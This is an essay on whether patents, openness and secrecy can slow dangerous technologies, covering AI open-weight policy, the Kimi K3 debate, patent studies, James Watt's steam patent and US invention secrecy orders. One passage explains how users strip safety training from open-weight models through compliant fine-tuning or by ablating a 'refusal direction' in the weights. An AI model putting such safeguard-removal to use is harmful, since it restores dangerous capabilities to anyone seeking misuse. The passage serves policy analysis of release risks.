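Some companies make a public promise instead of joining a patent pool. On 11 October 2024, OpenAI announced, "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". The promise covers a party only as long as it does not threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". According to Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* (2024), the company did not immediately respond when asked what it would count as defensive use or harm.

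The law firm MBHB argued in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that the last exception was broad enough to negate the promise. It said a company might "harm" OpenAI by competing with it, criticising it fairly, or selling a model that gives bad answers to shared customers. The firm added that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and that it probably wouldn't bind anyone who bought the patents.

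MBHB went too far in concluding that the pledge could not give an accused infringer a defence. American courts can stop a patent owner from suing someone it misled into thinking it would not sue, if that person relied on that belief and would be harmed as a result. But the pledge's exceptions are so vague that a user would struggle to show that OpenAI had misled anyone.

OpenAI also had few patents to give up. Law360 cited a May 2024 count of four, which covered training language models and creating images from text. MBHB found 11 that October and noted that others might still be unpublished. It thought OpenAI protected its main models as trade secrets, which the pledge doesn't mention.

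As a safety measure, the harm exception would let OpenAI sue someone who used one of its patented methods to attack its customers. It doesn't clearly cover harm to anyone else, and OpenAI has not promised to sue in either case.

Tesla's earlier pledge shows how a company can keep such a promise and still sue over its patents. In 2014 Tesla said it would not assert its patents against anyone who used its technology "in good faith". It later excluded companies that assert intellectual property against Tesla, challenge its patents or sell knockoffs, and listed the patents the pledge covered. In 2023 Tesla sued the Australian company CAP-XX over two battery patents that were not on the list. CAP-XX had sued a Tesla subsidiary four years earlier, and the companies settled both cases in 2024.

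### Patenting widely while sharing freely

Calvin and Leung described in 2020 how large AI developers collected patents for defence while giving software away. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to invalidate most kinds of software patent, although they owned many themselves. Sharing helped companies hire researchers, who wanted to publish their work. Even Apple, which was famous for secrecy, started a machine-learning journal in 2017. Sharing also brought in customers. Google gave away TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models, partly because it hoped developers would rent its computers to run what they built.

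The older companies still matched the patenting half of this strategy in 2023, when Microsoft alone received more than 1,800 US patents by MBHB's count. OpenAI, with only a handful of patents in 2024, did not. Sharing has declined for the most capable models. OpenAI and Google both offered mostly closed models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). American developers still share tools and some less capable models. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which gives users a firmer patent licence than the pledge does.

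One of Calvin and Leung's three future scenarios combined patent lawsuits with secrecy. Developers have become more secretive, but they usually cite fears of competition and misuse rather than patent suits.

### The argument over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it published the weights eleven days later. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* said the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was dramatically cheaper than its rivals. The US government accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing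 was considering limits on exports.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. It also noted that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

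The industry responded with an open letter on 24 July. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the final list had more than 270 names, according to Microsoft. Many signatories have commercial reasons to support the letter. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers, so both gain when more people run their own models. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". That phrase is vague enough that OpenAI could sign the letter days after urging caution.

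Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

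The White House did not include a ban in the voluntary framework it set out for AI developers that summer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework did not cover open models.

### What a ban could reach

Governments have restricted narrow kinds of software, such as strong encryption, but have never come close to outlawing open-source software as a whole. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that a ban on open-source AI is a real possibility. They point to California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers continuing duties after a model's release that they could not have fulfilled if they had published its weights.

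Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would involve and whether a government could carry it out. The government would have to choose whether to forbid its own developers to publish weights, websites to host them, cloud companies to run them or businesses to use them. Amodei thought a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban on publication wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and no ban would remove copies that people already had.

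A rule for cloud companies might restrain criminals more than supporters of openness admit, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so running it requires several of the most expensive data-centre chips. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it. A government can order cloud companies in its territory not to offer the model, but it can't give that order to companies abroad. The rule also wouldn't affect small models, which run on an ordinary computer.

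A ban would also face legal challenges in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections regardless. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. At the Atlantic Council, opponents of a ban on Chinese models would rather "regulate conduct, not code". That principle works best when officials can catch the person responsible before the damage is done.

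### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft, distillation and other security threats. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed that a company using this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

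The three think many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are unpredictable. The big American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. If a company released a model only when equally strong ones were already available to download, it would give attackers little they didn't already have.

The bargain depends on the evaluators, because both the company and officials would have reasons to prefer that a model pass. The company would want to keep its antitrust protection, and officials would want the promised models. Congress would also have to specify whether a company keeps its protection when its model is too dangerous to release. If it didn't, the companies with the most dangerous models would be the least free to cooperate on safety.

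### Weights that nobody can recall

Opponents of unrestricted release object most strongly to its permanence. The signatories of the July letter themselves accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A company that discovers a serious danger in a closed model can change the model's safeguards or switch it off. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a safer version, which people who want to misuse the model have no reason to adopt.

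Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but that training leaves most of its dangerous knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on examples in which it complies, or disable refusal more directly by editing the weights. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers that can represent a point in space. Thinking Machines cites research that traced refusal to a single direction in that space. If a user changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce a signal in that direction, it rarely refuses and keeps nearly all of its knowledge.

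*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it to an ordinary task, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Defenders of openness reply that closed models are not secure either, because users find ways around their safeguards and thieves might steal the weights. These risks are real, but a provider can block a workaround once it learns of it, and stolen weights are at first available only to the thief.

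They also argue that one company's restraint achieves little if another company publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed Opus 4 model as potentially risky for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an updated R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though these did not measure the weapons risk. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. Keeping a model closed may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by only a few months, although defenders can use that time to prepare.

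Thinking Machines has tried to address the concern that safeguards can be removed by testing for the worst case. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

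This is a better test than checking whether a model refuses. But when many developers compare each model only with those already available, small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more useful to attackers than the last, the tenth is 63% more useful than the model they started from. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

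### Release by degrees

Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers release risky models in stages, or give researchers access without publishing the weights. More recent proposals arrange these options on a scale, with the developer giving up some control at each step.

| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send requests to the model | Monitor use, change safeguards, cut off access |
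| Hosted fine-tuning | Retrain the model on the developer's servers | Monitor use, maintain safeguards, cut off access |
| Download for approved researchers | Inspect and change the weights | Choose the recipients and set security rules |
| Open weights | Run, change and share the model | Publish another version |

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models fully open and limit downloads only for those that exceed a risk threshold and have clear scientific value. They compare this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data. Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It would let defenders use a model first so they can fix weaknesses, then widen access if the results are reassuring.

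Limiting downloads to approved users is the weakest restriction, because one dishonest recipient can make the model public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Hosted fine-tuning avoids this risk and still lets researchers adapt a model, but they can't run it without the provider.

Nobody has yet agreed on the thresholds. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and how to measure whether society is ready. The company also makes this decision itself, even though it has a product to launch. Amodei and Just Security prefer compulsory tests for both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Compulsory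 tests could stop a release in countries that required them, but Amodei thinks they would need to be global to be effective. He hopes that China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Cyberattacks and engineered viruses

The case for openness is strongest where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, and software is the best example. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of new security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. Software maintainers who have such a model can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to everyone. Small projects and poorer countries can't always count on a place in a closed company's early-access programme, so an open model may be their only way to do this.

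Defenders benefit from getting a model before attackers do. Hospitals and factories often run software that nobody has updated for years, and an attacker with the same model can search it for flaws. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this reason. A similar head start before an open release would keep much of the benefit of openness and remove some of the danger.

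The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. One successful attacker could be enough to cause a pandemic, so releasing such a model openly could be dangerous even though most people who download it are honest.

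Biology may also be where developers can best make an open model safe. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular protocols, conditions and results that a model learns from particular documents. If developers remove those documents before training, a user who strips out the model's refusals will get less dangerous knowledge from it. Early experiments reduced models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. But a more capable model might work out the missing facts by reasoning, and a determined user might find the documents and train the model on them.

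## Whether enforcing patents slows a technology down

People who want to block a technology with patents assume that enforcing a patent slows everyone else's work, while those who want governments to refuse patents assume that the prospect of getting one speeds work up. Both can be right, because the prospect of a patent encourages the first inventor, and the patent can then obstruct later ones. Many defenders of open source also think patents obstruct later inventors, but they consider this a fault. Economists have tried to measure the obstruction with court records and gene databases, and they have argued for two decades over one steam-engine patent.

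### Why the effect is hard to measure

Economic theory does not settle whether enforcing patents slows a technology down. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) presents a small model in which a patent can either help or hinder later invention. Suppose two companies could each spend $60 million to develop an improvement to an existing invention. The improvement will be worth either $110 million or $80 million to whichever company patents it. The companies know which, but the owner of the original invention does not.

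If nobody owns the original, both companies are free to try to improve it. But if both invest, each has only an even chance of getting the new patent and expects to lose money. In the model, each therefore invests with probability 2(*v* − *c*)/*v*, where *v* is the improvement's value and *c* its cost, and sometimes neither invests. If someone does own the original, the owner can prevent this wasteful race by selling a licence to just one company. But the owner has to guess what to charge, because a company will always pay $20 million but will pay $50 million only if the improvement is the valuable kind.

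| Chance that the improvement is worth $110 million | Fee that earns the owner most on average | Chance that someone develops it with a patent on the original | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $20 million | 100% | 82% |
| 50% | $50 million | 50% | 87% |

In the first row, the patent helps. In the second, the owner takes a risk by asking for the higher fee, and half the time there is no deal and the improvement isn't made.

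It is hard to measure which case is more common because nobody keeps a full list of which inventions build on which. Promising technologies also attract both more patents and more follow-on work, so a simple comparison could find more follow-on work around patented inventions even if the patents were holding that work back.

### 1,357 court decisions

Galasso and Schankerman used the Federal Circuit appeals court as something close to an experiment. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the majority decides. One judge voted to strike patents down in 24% of cases and another in 76%. Whether a patent owner draws three sceptical judges therefore has nothing to do with how promising the technology is.

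For each case, Galasso and Schankerman calculated how likely the panel was to strike down a patent, based on its judges' votes in all their other cases. If each of three judges votes against patents 30% of the time, a majority will do so about 22% of the time. If each does so 50% of the time, a majority will also do so 50% of the time. The economists used these differences between panels to separate the effect of losing a patent from the effect of how promising the technology was.

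The study covers 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents, made between 1983 and 2008. The court struck down at least one claim in 39% of the decisions. The study measures follow-on invention by counting how often other owners' patents cited the disputed patent in the five years after the decision. American applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has struck them down, so a patent does not lose citations merely because it is no longer valid.

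A simple comparison showed no link between whether a patent was struck down and how often it was later cited. When Galasso and Schankerman used the random assignment of judges to isolate the effect, they found that striking down a patent raised citations by about 50%, though their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 120%. The increase began only after two years and lasted until about the seventh. This delay suggests that companies were starting new projects, since publicity from the court case would have raised citations sooner. Striking down patents more than 15 years old, which would soon have expired anyway, had no effect.

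The effect varied widely between fields. Citations rose by an estimated 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203% in electronics and 178% in computers and communications, but did not change significantly in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The electronics estimate is the least certain, because it was no longer significant when Galasso and Schankerman analysed that field's cases separately. They also counted requests for regulatory approval for medical instruments and clinical trials for drugs, and both results agreed with the citation results.

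They attribute the pattern to failed negotiations. A medical scanner may contain many patented parts that belong to different companies, so its maker needs many licences, and any of the deals can fall through. A new drug usually depends on only a few patents. The whole effect came from small firms building on large firms' patents. When a large firm lost a patent, citations to it from firms with only a handful of patents rose by about 520%. A small firm has few patents to offer in exchange for a licence, so it is less able to settle a dispute without going to court.

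Most of these owners presumably wanted to make money from their patents. Trolls appeared in only 12 of the cases. An activist who turned down every offer might hold back law-abiding companies much more. But the study probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary patent, because only about one US patent in 2,000 reached a validity ruling in this court, and those patents were unusually valuable. Fabian Gaessler and colleagues later studied many more challenges, at the European Patent Office, and found a smaller average rise, of about 16%.

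### What citations show about danger

Applicants and examiners cite an earlier patent because they think it is relevant to a later one, so a citation doesn't show whether the later invention made the technology safer or more dangerous. If a court struck down a patent on an enzyme that cuts DNA, later patents on a more accurate enzyme, a test that detects the enzyme's use, and a method of making a virus deadlier would each add one citation.

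Counting citations in later patents misses use of a technology by criminals, weapons laboratories that keep their work secret, and academics who publish papers without seeking patents. Galasso and Schankerman found that after courts invalidated US patents, citations rose significantly only from American patent owners, so their results are poor evidence on whether a US patent slows proliferation abroad.

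Some of the extra citations may also come from companies that switched methods. After a court struck down a patent, citations to its two closest substitutes fell by about 15%, which could account for a fifth of the rise in citations to the patent itself. A company that switches to a cheaper method may not gain any new capability.

### The genome studies

If striking down a patent raises follow-on work by 50%, the patent had been suppressing about a third of the work that would have been done without it. Galasso and Schankerman point out that two earlier studies of biomedical research found reductions of 20% to 40%. In one, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2007) found that citations to scientific papers fell after the patent office granted a patent on the same discovery.

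In the other study, Heidi Williams (2013) examined Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read human DNA. Celera reached some genes first and sold access to its data under restrictive contracts. Within about two years, the public project had read the same genes and released the data to everyone. Years after the restrictions ended, scientists still published less about the genes Celera had held, and companies developed fewer diagnostic tests from them.

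Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) examined patents on human genes and reached a different result. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman had used differences between judges. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or product development.

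One likely reason is that Celera did not rely on patents. It kept its data in its own database and controlled access by contract, whereas a patent publishes the gene's sequence. Enforcement probably also matters. Most owners of gene patents left researchers alone, and many scientists ignored the patents. Myriad, which used its patents to stop competing tests for breast-cancer risk, was an exception. The patent owners in Galasso and Schankerman's sample had all fought their cases as far as an appeals court. An activist therefore could not expect to slow a field just by holding a patent, and would have to be ready to sue.

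### The dispute over James Watt's patent

In the eighteenth century, British mines pumped out water with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine. It filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Reheating the cylinder for every stroke wasted a lot of coal. James Watt added a condenser, a separate vessel where the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, collected royalties on the engines and sued competitors.

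Newcomen's and Watt's engines both used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. In a high-pressure engine, the steam pushes the piston directly. It doesn't need a condenser and can be small enough to drive a locomotive, but its boiler is more likely to explode. Watt's patent is a useful test because it was in force while inventors were starting to work on this more powerful and more dangerous kind of engine.

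Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent delayed high-pressure steam by about 16 years. Boulton and Watt stopped their employee William Murdoch from developing a high-pressure engine he had built in the early 1780s. They also sued Jonathan Hornblower, who had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, because his engine used a separate condenser. They won, and other inventors then withheld their improvements until Watt's patent expired. Boldrin and Levine also note that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it. Fuel efficiency hardly changed during the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

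These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Boldrin and Levine's estimates imply that total steam power grew by about 5.0% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 5.3% a year from 1800 to 1830. Britain added more horsepower after 1800 mainly because it already had more engines. The rise in efficiency they describe began ten years after the patent expired.

George Selgin and John Turner have disputed the story in three articles. *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) replied to an earlier version, in which Boldrin and Levine claimed that the patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by up to two decades. After Boldrin and Levine revised their account, Selgin and Turner objected in *Watt, Again?* that it still exaggerated the harm. In their fullest reply, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), they accept that high-pressure engines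 developed only after 1800 but blame other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too risky. They suggest that the patent may even have hastened high-pressure steam by giving the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to design around Watt's condenser.

Their legal argument is that British law did not allow anyone to patent a general idea. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, found this persuasive. On this reading, Watt's patent covered the condenser but not engines that released their steam into the open air. But the patent did mention engines that worked "by the force of steam only", and an inventor in the 1790s could not be sure how a court would read those words. Three lawyers later told Trevithick that the words would not count against him, but by then Watt's patent had expired and the dispute was about Trevithick's own patent.

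The case against Watt is stronger for Hornblower's engine, which did use the condenser. Its second cylinder drew extra work from steam that had already pushed the piston in the first. Boldrin and Levine describe it as significantly more efficient than Watt's. However, Richard Trevithick's son Francis argued in his *Life of Richard Trevithick* that the design failed because Hornblower used low-pressure steam, which has little force left to push a second piston.

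Historians also disagree about how Boulton and Watt treated other engine makers. The economist Frederic Scherer, whom Boldrin and Levine quote, concluded that Boulton and Watt's refusal to license the condenser to those makers "clearly retarded" improvements. In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, Bottomley (2021) used new archival material to argue that the partners disliked going to court and were ultimately willing to license.

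Whether or not Watt's patent slowed the development of steam engines, its effect on the British economy was small. Langlois reports Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. A patent on that engine can hardly have delayed the whole Industrial Revolution by decades, though it could have delayed one type of engine.

### Watt's view of high pressure

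All the testimony that Watt opposed high-pressure steam as dangerous is second-hand, and much of it comes from his rival Richard Trevithick. In a letter of October 1803, printed by Francis Trevithick, Richard wrote that Boulton and Watt were telling a customer they had long known about strong steam but thought it too risky to leave to "careless enginemen". In 1804 he complained that they had "strained every nerve" to get Parliament to stop his engines on safety grounds. Francis Trevithick also records that Richard wrote, near the end of his life, that Watt had said he deserved hanging. In another story, Watt was told that Trevithick was using steam at 40 pounds per square inch, and answered that he could run his own engine at 100 but "would not be the engineman".

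Watt had other reasons to avoid strong steam. According to Andrew Carnegie's biography of him, which Electric Scotland reproduces in part, the main one was that it leaked past the piston. Watt himself wrote to Trevithick's partner Samuel Homfray that none of his experiments with it had worked. He and Boulton were also losing orders. Trevithick reported that customers in Wales were replacing Boulton and Watt's engines with his.

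The danger was real, and Watt probably believed it was. But these remarks all seem to date from after 1800, and none shows that he had used his patent to protect the public. If Trevithick's account is right, Watt and Boulton asked for a safety law only after they could no longer sue.

### Open engineering in Cornwall

Cornwall's tin and copper mines flooded easily, and the coal for their pumping engines had to come by sea from Wales. In 1811 the mine owners began to pay for *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication on the engines' performance. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* says it gave each engine's design, operating procedures and "duty", the number of pounds of water the engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. In 1798 the Cornish average had been about 17 million pounds.

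The reports let any engineer see which designs worked best and copy them. Nobody could yet explain scientifically why high-pressure steam saved fuel, so comparing many engines was the best guide available. Efficiency began to improve steadily soon after the reports started and kept rising quickly until about 1846.

Cornish engineers also nearly stopped patenting. They took out 12 of Britain's 128 steam-engine patents up to 1812, but only 9 of the next 1,007. Arthur Woolf, who had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1804, tried to charge the mines a share of their fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most owners waited to install the engine until his patent expired in 1818. When he invented an important valve in 1823, he did not patent it. In 1841, James Sims patented an engine that performed among the best in the county, but most mine owners preferred not to use it because of the patent.

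The arrangement suited the investors who paid for it, because they usually held shares in several mines and gained when an improvement at one spread to the rest. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good figure in the *Reporter* brought an engineer more work. People proposed similar reports for the textile districts of northern England, but none were set up.

Nuvolari credits the shared reports with the rise in efficiency. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because Cornish engineers were adopting high-pressure steam in the same years and expensive coal gave them a strong reason to save fuel. Still, efficiency rose after the reports began in 1811, not when Watt's patent expired in 1800. Engineers can use an invention once its patent expires, but they may improve it much faster if they also compare results.

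Engineers outside Cornwall could read about the Cornish engines but did not believe the reports. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the heat theory of the day that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and accused the Cornish of claiming impossible results. Watt's low-pressure engine remained the usual choice outside Cornwall until at least the late 1840s. William Fairbairn, a leading Lancashire engineer, said he had spent years contending with manufacturers' "fears and prejudices" about high pressure. No patent of Watt's prevented them from adopting high-pressure engines in this period, which supports Selgin and Turner's explanation of the earlier delay.

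### Boiler explosions

In 1803 one of Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich. The boy in charge had gone to catch eels and left a labourer to watch the engine, with the safety valve fastened down. The labourer thought the engine was running too fast and stopped it without freeing the valve. Pressure built up until the cast-iron boiler burst. The explosion killed three people immediately, and a fourth died later. It threw one piece of iron, weighing about 250 kilograms, more than 100 metres.

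After the explosion, Trevithick decided to fit future engines with two safety valves and a pressure gauge designed to let the steam out if a valve stuck. He also resolved never again to let the fire touch cast iron. He wrote that no customer had stopped using an engine because of the accident. He had a commercial reason to make high-pressure engines safer, since Boulton and Watt were publicising the explosion.

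Cornish engineers shared safety devices as well as ways to save coal. A boiler can overheat and fail if its water runs low, so its operator needs to know the water level. In 1833 Richard Hosking invented a gauge that showed the level at a glance. He did not patent it, and a local learned society gave him a prize and published a detailed description. But an engineer writing in 1844 found the gauge "almost unknown" outside Cornwall. Publishing a safety device did not ensure that the people who needed it would use it. The *Reporter* also ranked engines by their duty, so it rewarded engineers for saving coal rather than for avoiding accidents.

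After a boiler exploded at Stockport in 1851, Fairbairn called for an association to keep records of performance, as Cornwall did, and also of safety. He helped found one in Manchester in 1855, modelled on the *Reporter*. The association gave members reports on the condition of their boilers and identified each firm by number, so that owners could share information without publicly admitting that they had a dangerous boiler. Only a small proportion of steam users joined.

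Governments eventually made some safety measures compulsory. In 1852 the United States required inspections of steamboat boilers and licences for the engineers who ran them, and deaths from steamboat explosions fell. Britain began official inquiries into boiler explosions in 1882. Open designs gave engineers better boilers to choose from, but voluntary sharing did not reach the owners who were least careful about safety.

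### How much delay, and to what

Watt's patent could plausibly have delayed high-pressure steam by at most 16 years. This assumes that Murdoch would have succeeded in the 1780s with the metalworking of the time. Trevithick was making models of his engine by about 1796 and had an engine running at up to 145 pounds per square inch in 1802, so the patent can have delayed him by only about four years. If Selgin and Turner are right that the patent pushed him towards high pressure, it caused no delay.

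The modern studies suggest that an enforced patent can prevent about a third of follow-on work in some fields and almost none in others. If researchers worked at two-thirds of their normal pace, a four-year project would take six years. This estimate is rough at best, because citations are a poor measure of progress and a company may find a substitute sooner.

None of this evidence shows that the delay fell mainly on the dangerous part of a technology. Watt's patent covered the condenser, which was part of the safer engine, so an inventor who wanted to avoid paying for it had a reason to build an engine that was more likely to explode. Someone who hopes to make a technology safer with a patent would need to patent the hazardous step itself, after checking that the most likely substitute is not more dangerous.

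## Whether publishing patents spreads the danger

Anyone who wants to control a technology with a patent has to describe it, and the patent office then publishes the description. In *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, Keller (2026) calls patent filings the world's largest database of "open-source intelligence". The term means information that spies and competitors can collect legally, and it is unrelated to open-source licences. How much a patent helps someone who wants to misuse the invention depends on what the applicant had to explain and on what the reader already knows.

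### What applicants have to explain

Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that an American patent's instructions only have to be clear to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This imagined reader is a trained specialist, so applicants can leave out whatever specialists already know. In *Amgen*, the Supreme Court also accepted that a description can be adequate even if a specialist needs to do a reasonable amount of testing to make the invention work.

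Applicants must also describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention. Since 2011, however, American courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for failing to disclose it, so the rule is hard to enforce.

Patent examiners work from documents and almost never ask for a demonstration. Software applicants usually don't have to supply source code, because courts assume that a competent programmer can write it from a description of what the program does. An applicant patenting a new microbe may have to deposit a sample with an approved collection if a specialist could not reproduce the microbe from a written description. The sample becomes available to others after the patent is granted, though laws on dangerous pathogens still limit who can receive it.

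### What a patent leaves out

Inventors usually apply for patents before they have learned to make the invention reliably or in quantity. Their patents rarely explain how to recognise that a step has gone wrong, which supplier's materials work best or how to keep a large batch from spoiling. Companies that license a patented process often pay extra for this know-how and for visits from the inventor's engineers. James Watt's patent on the separate condenser included no drawings, and judges in the 1790s disagreed about whether it explained enough.

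Know-how matters a great deal in making weapons. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and access to the published literature, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon.

Legal scholars disagree about how much anyone learns from patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, cites several who point out that much of the information is available elsewhere, that lawyers draft patents to disclose as little as possible, and that inventors have legal reasons to avoid reading them. But he cites evidence that some inventors, for example in nanotechnology, use patents for background knowledge, and that better access to patent documents increased patenting nearby.

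SpaceX has said that it avoids patents because Chinese competitors would use them "as a recipe book" (Gross 2019, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*). A good description of a design may be most of what a rival rocket company lacks, since it already has engineers and factories, but an amateur would need those too. Publishing a patent therefore probably helps well-equipped companies and states more than it helps lone criminals.

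### Published weapons patents

Patent offices in Britain and the United States have published patents on chemical and toxin weapons, including some that the two governments had themselves obtained. Journalists and members of the public later found the patents in libraries or online and were alarmed that anyone could read them. These cases show that a government can release dangerous instructions through its own patent office, though the alarm isn't evidence that the patents helped an attacker.

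The criteria officials use to end secrecy may explain some of these releases. During the Second World War, according to Gross, American reviewers could lift a secrecy order once the enemy had comparable technology or the invention had lost its strategic value. These criteria make sense if the only concern is a rival army, but a weapon that every major army understands or no longer wants could still be new and useful to a terrorist group.

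### How a secrecy order works

The US government can stop a patent application from being published under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made wartime powers permanent. The process has five steps:

1. Patent office staff compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified. Nestor reports that a version from 1971 included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare.
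2. The staff send any application that matches the list to the defence agency concerned. If the head of that agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
3. The order forbids the inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, to disclose it. The office can continue to examine the application but does not publish it or grant a patent. Anyone who breaks the order risks a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison and the loss of the patent rights.
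4. The order lasts for a year. The agency can renew it every year for as long as it thinks the national interest requires.
5. The inventor can petition to have the order lifted or changed, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce if the petition fails. The inventor can also claim compensation.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three kinds of secrecy order that the Commissioner can impose. The mildest is meant to prevent unlawful exports and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain friendly countries. The second requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified document. The third covers cases that do not fit the other two. Inventors can't avoid these orders by applying abroad first, because they need a licence to do so until six months after filing at home.

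Few inventors challenge a secrecy order. The patent office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to permit disclosure or change its terms. It forwards these petitions to the defence agencies, so an inventor has to persuade the same officials who asked for secrecy, often without knowing why they asked.

Compensation is also hard to get. An inventor can claim for the damage that secrecy caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But an inventor who has never been allowed to sell a product will struggle to prove what it would have earned. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

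### Who receives secrecy orders

The latest official count, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The patent office had issued 356 new orders in the previous 12 months, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. An unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), gives a figure of 6,543 for 2025, which is consistent with the official count but has no official source.

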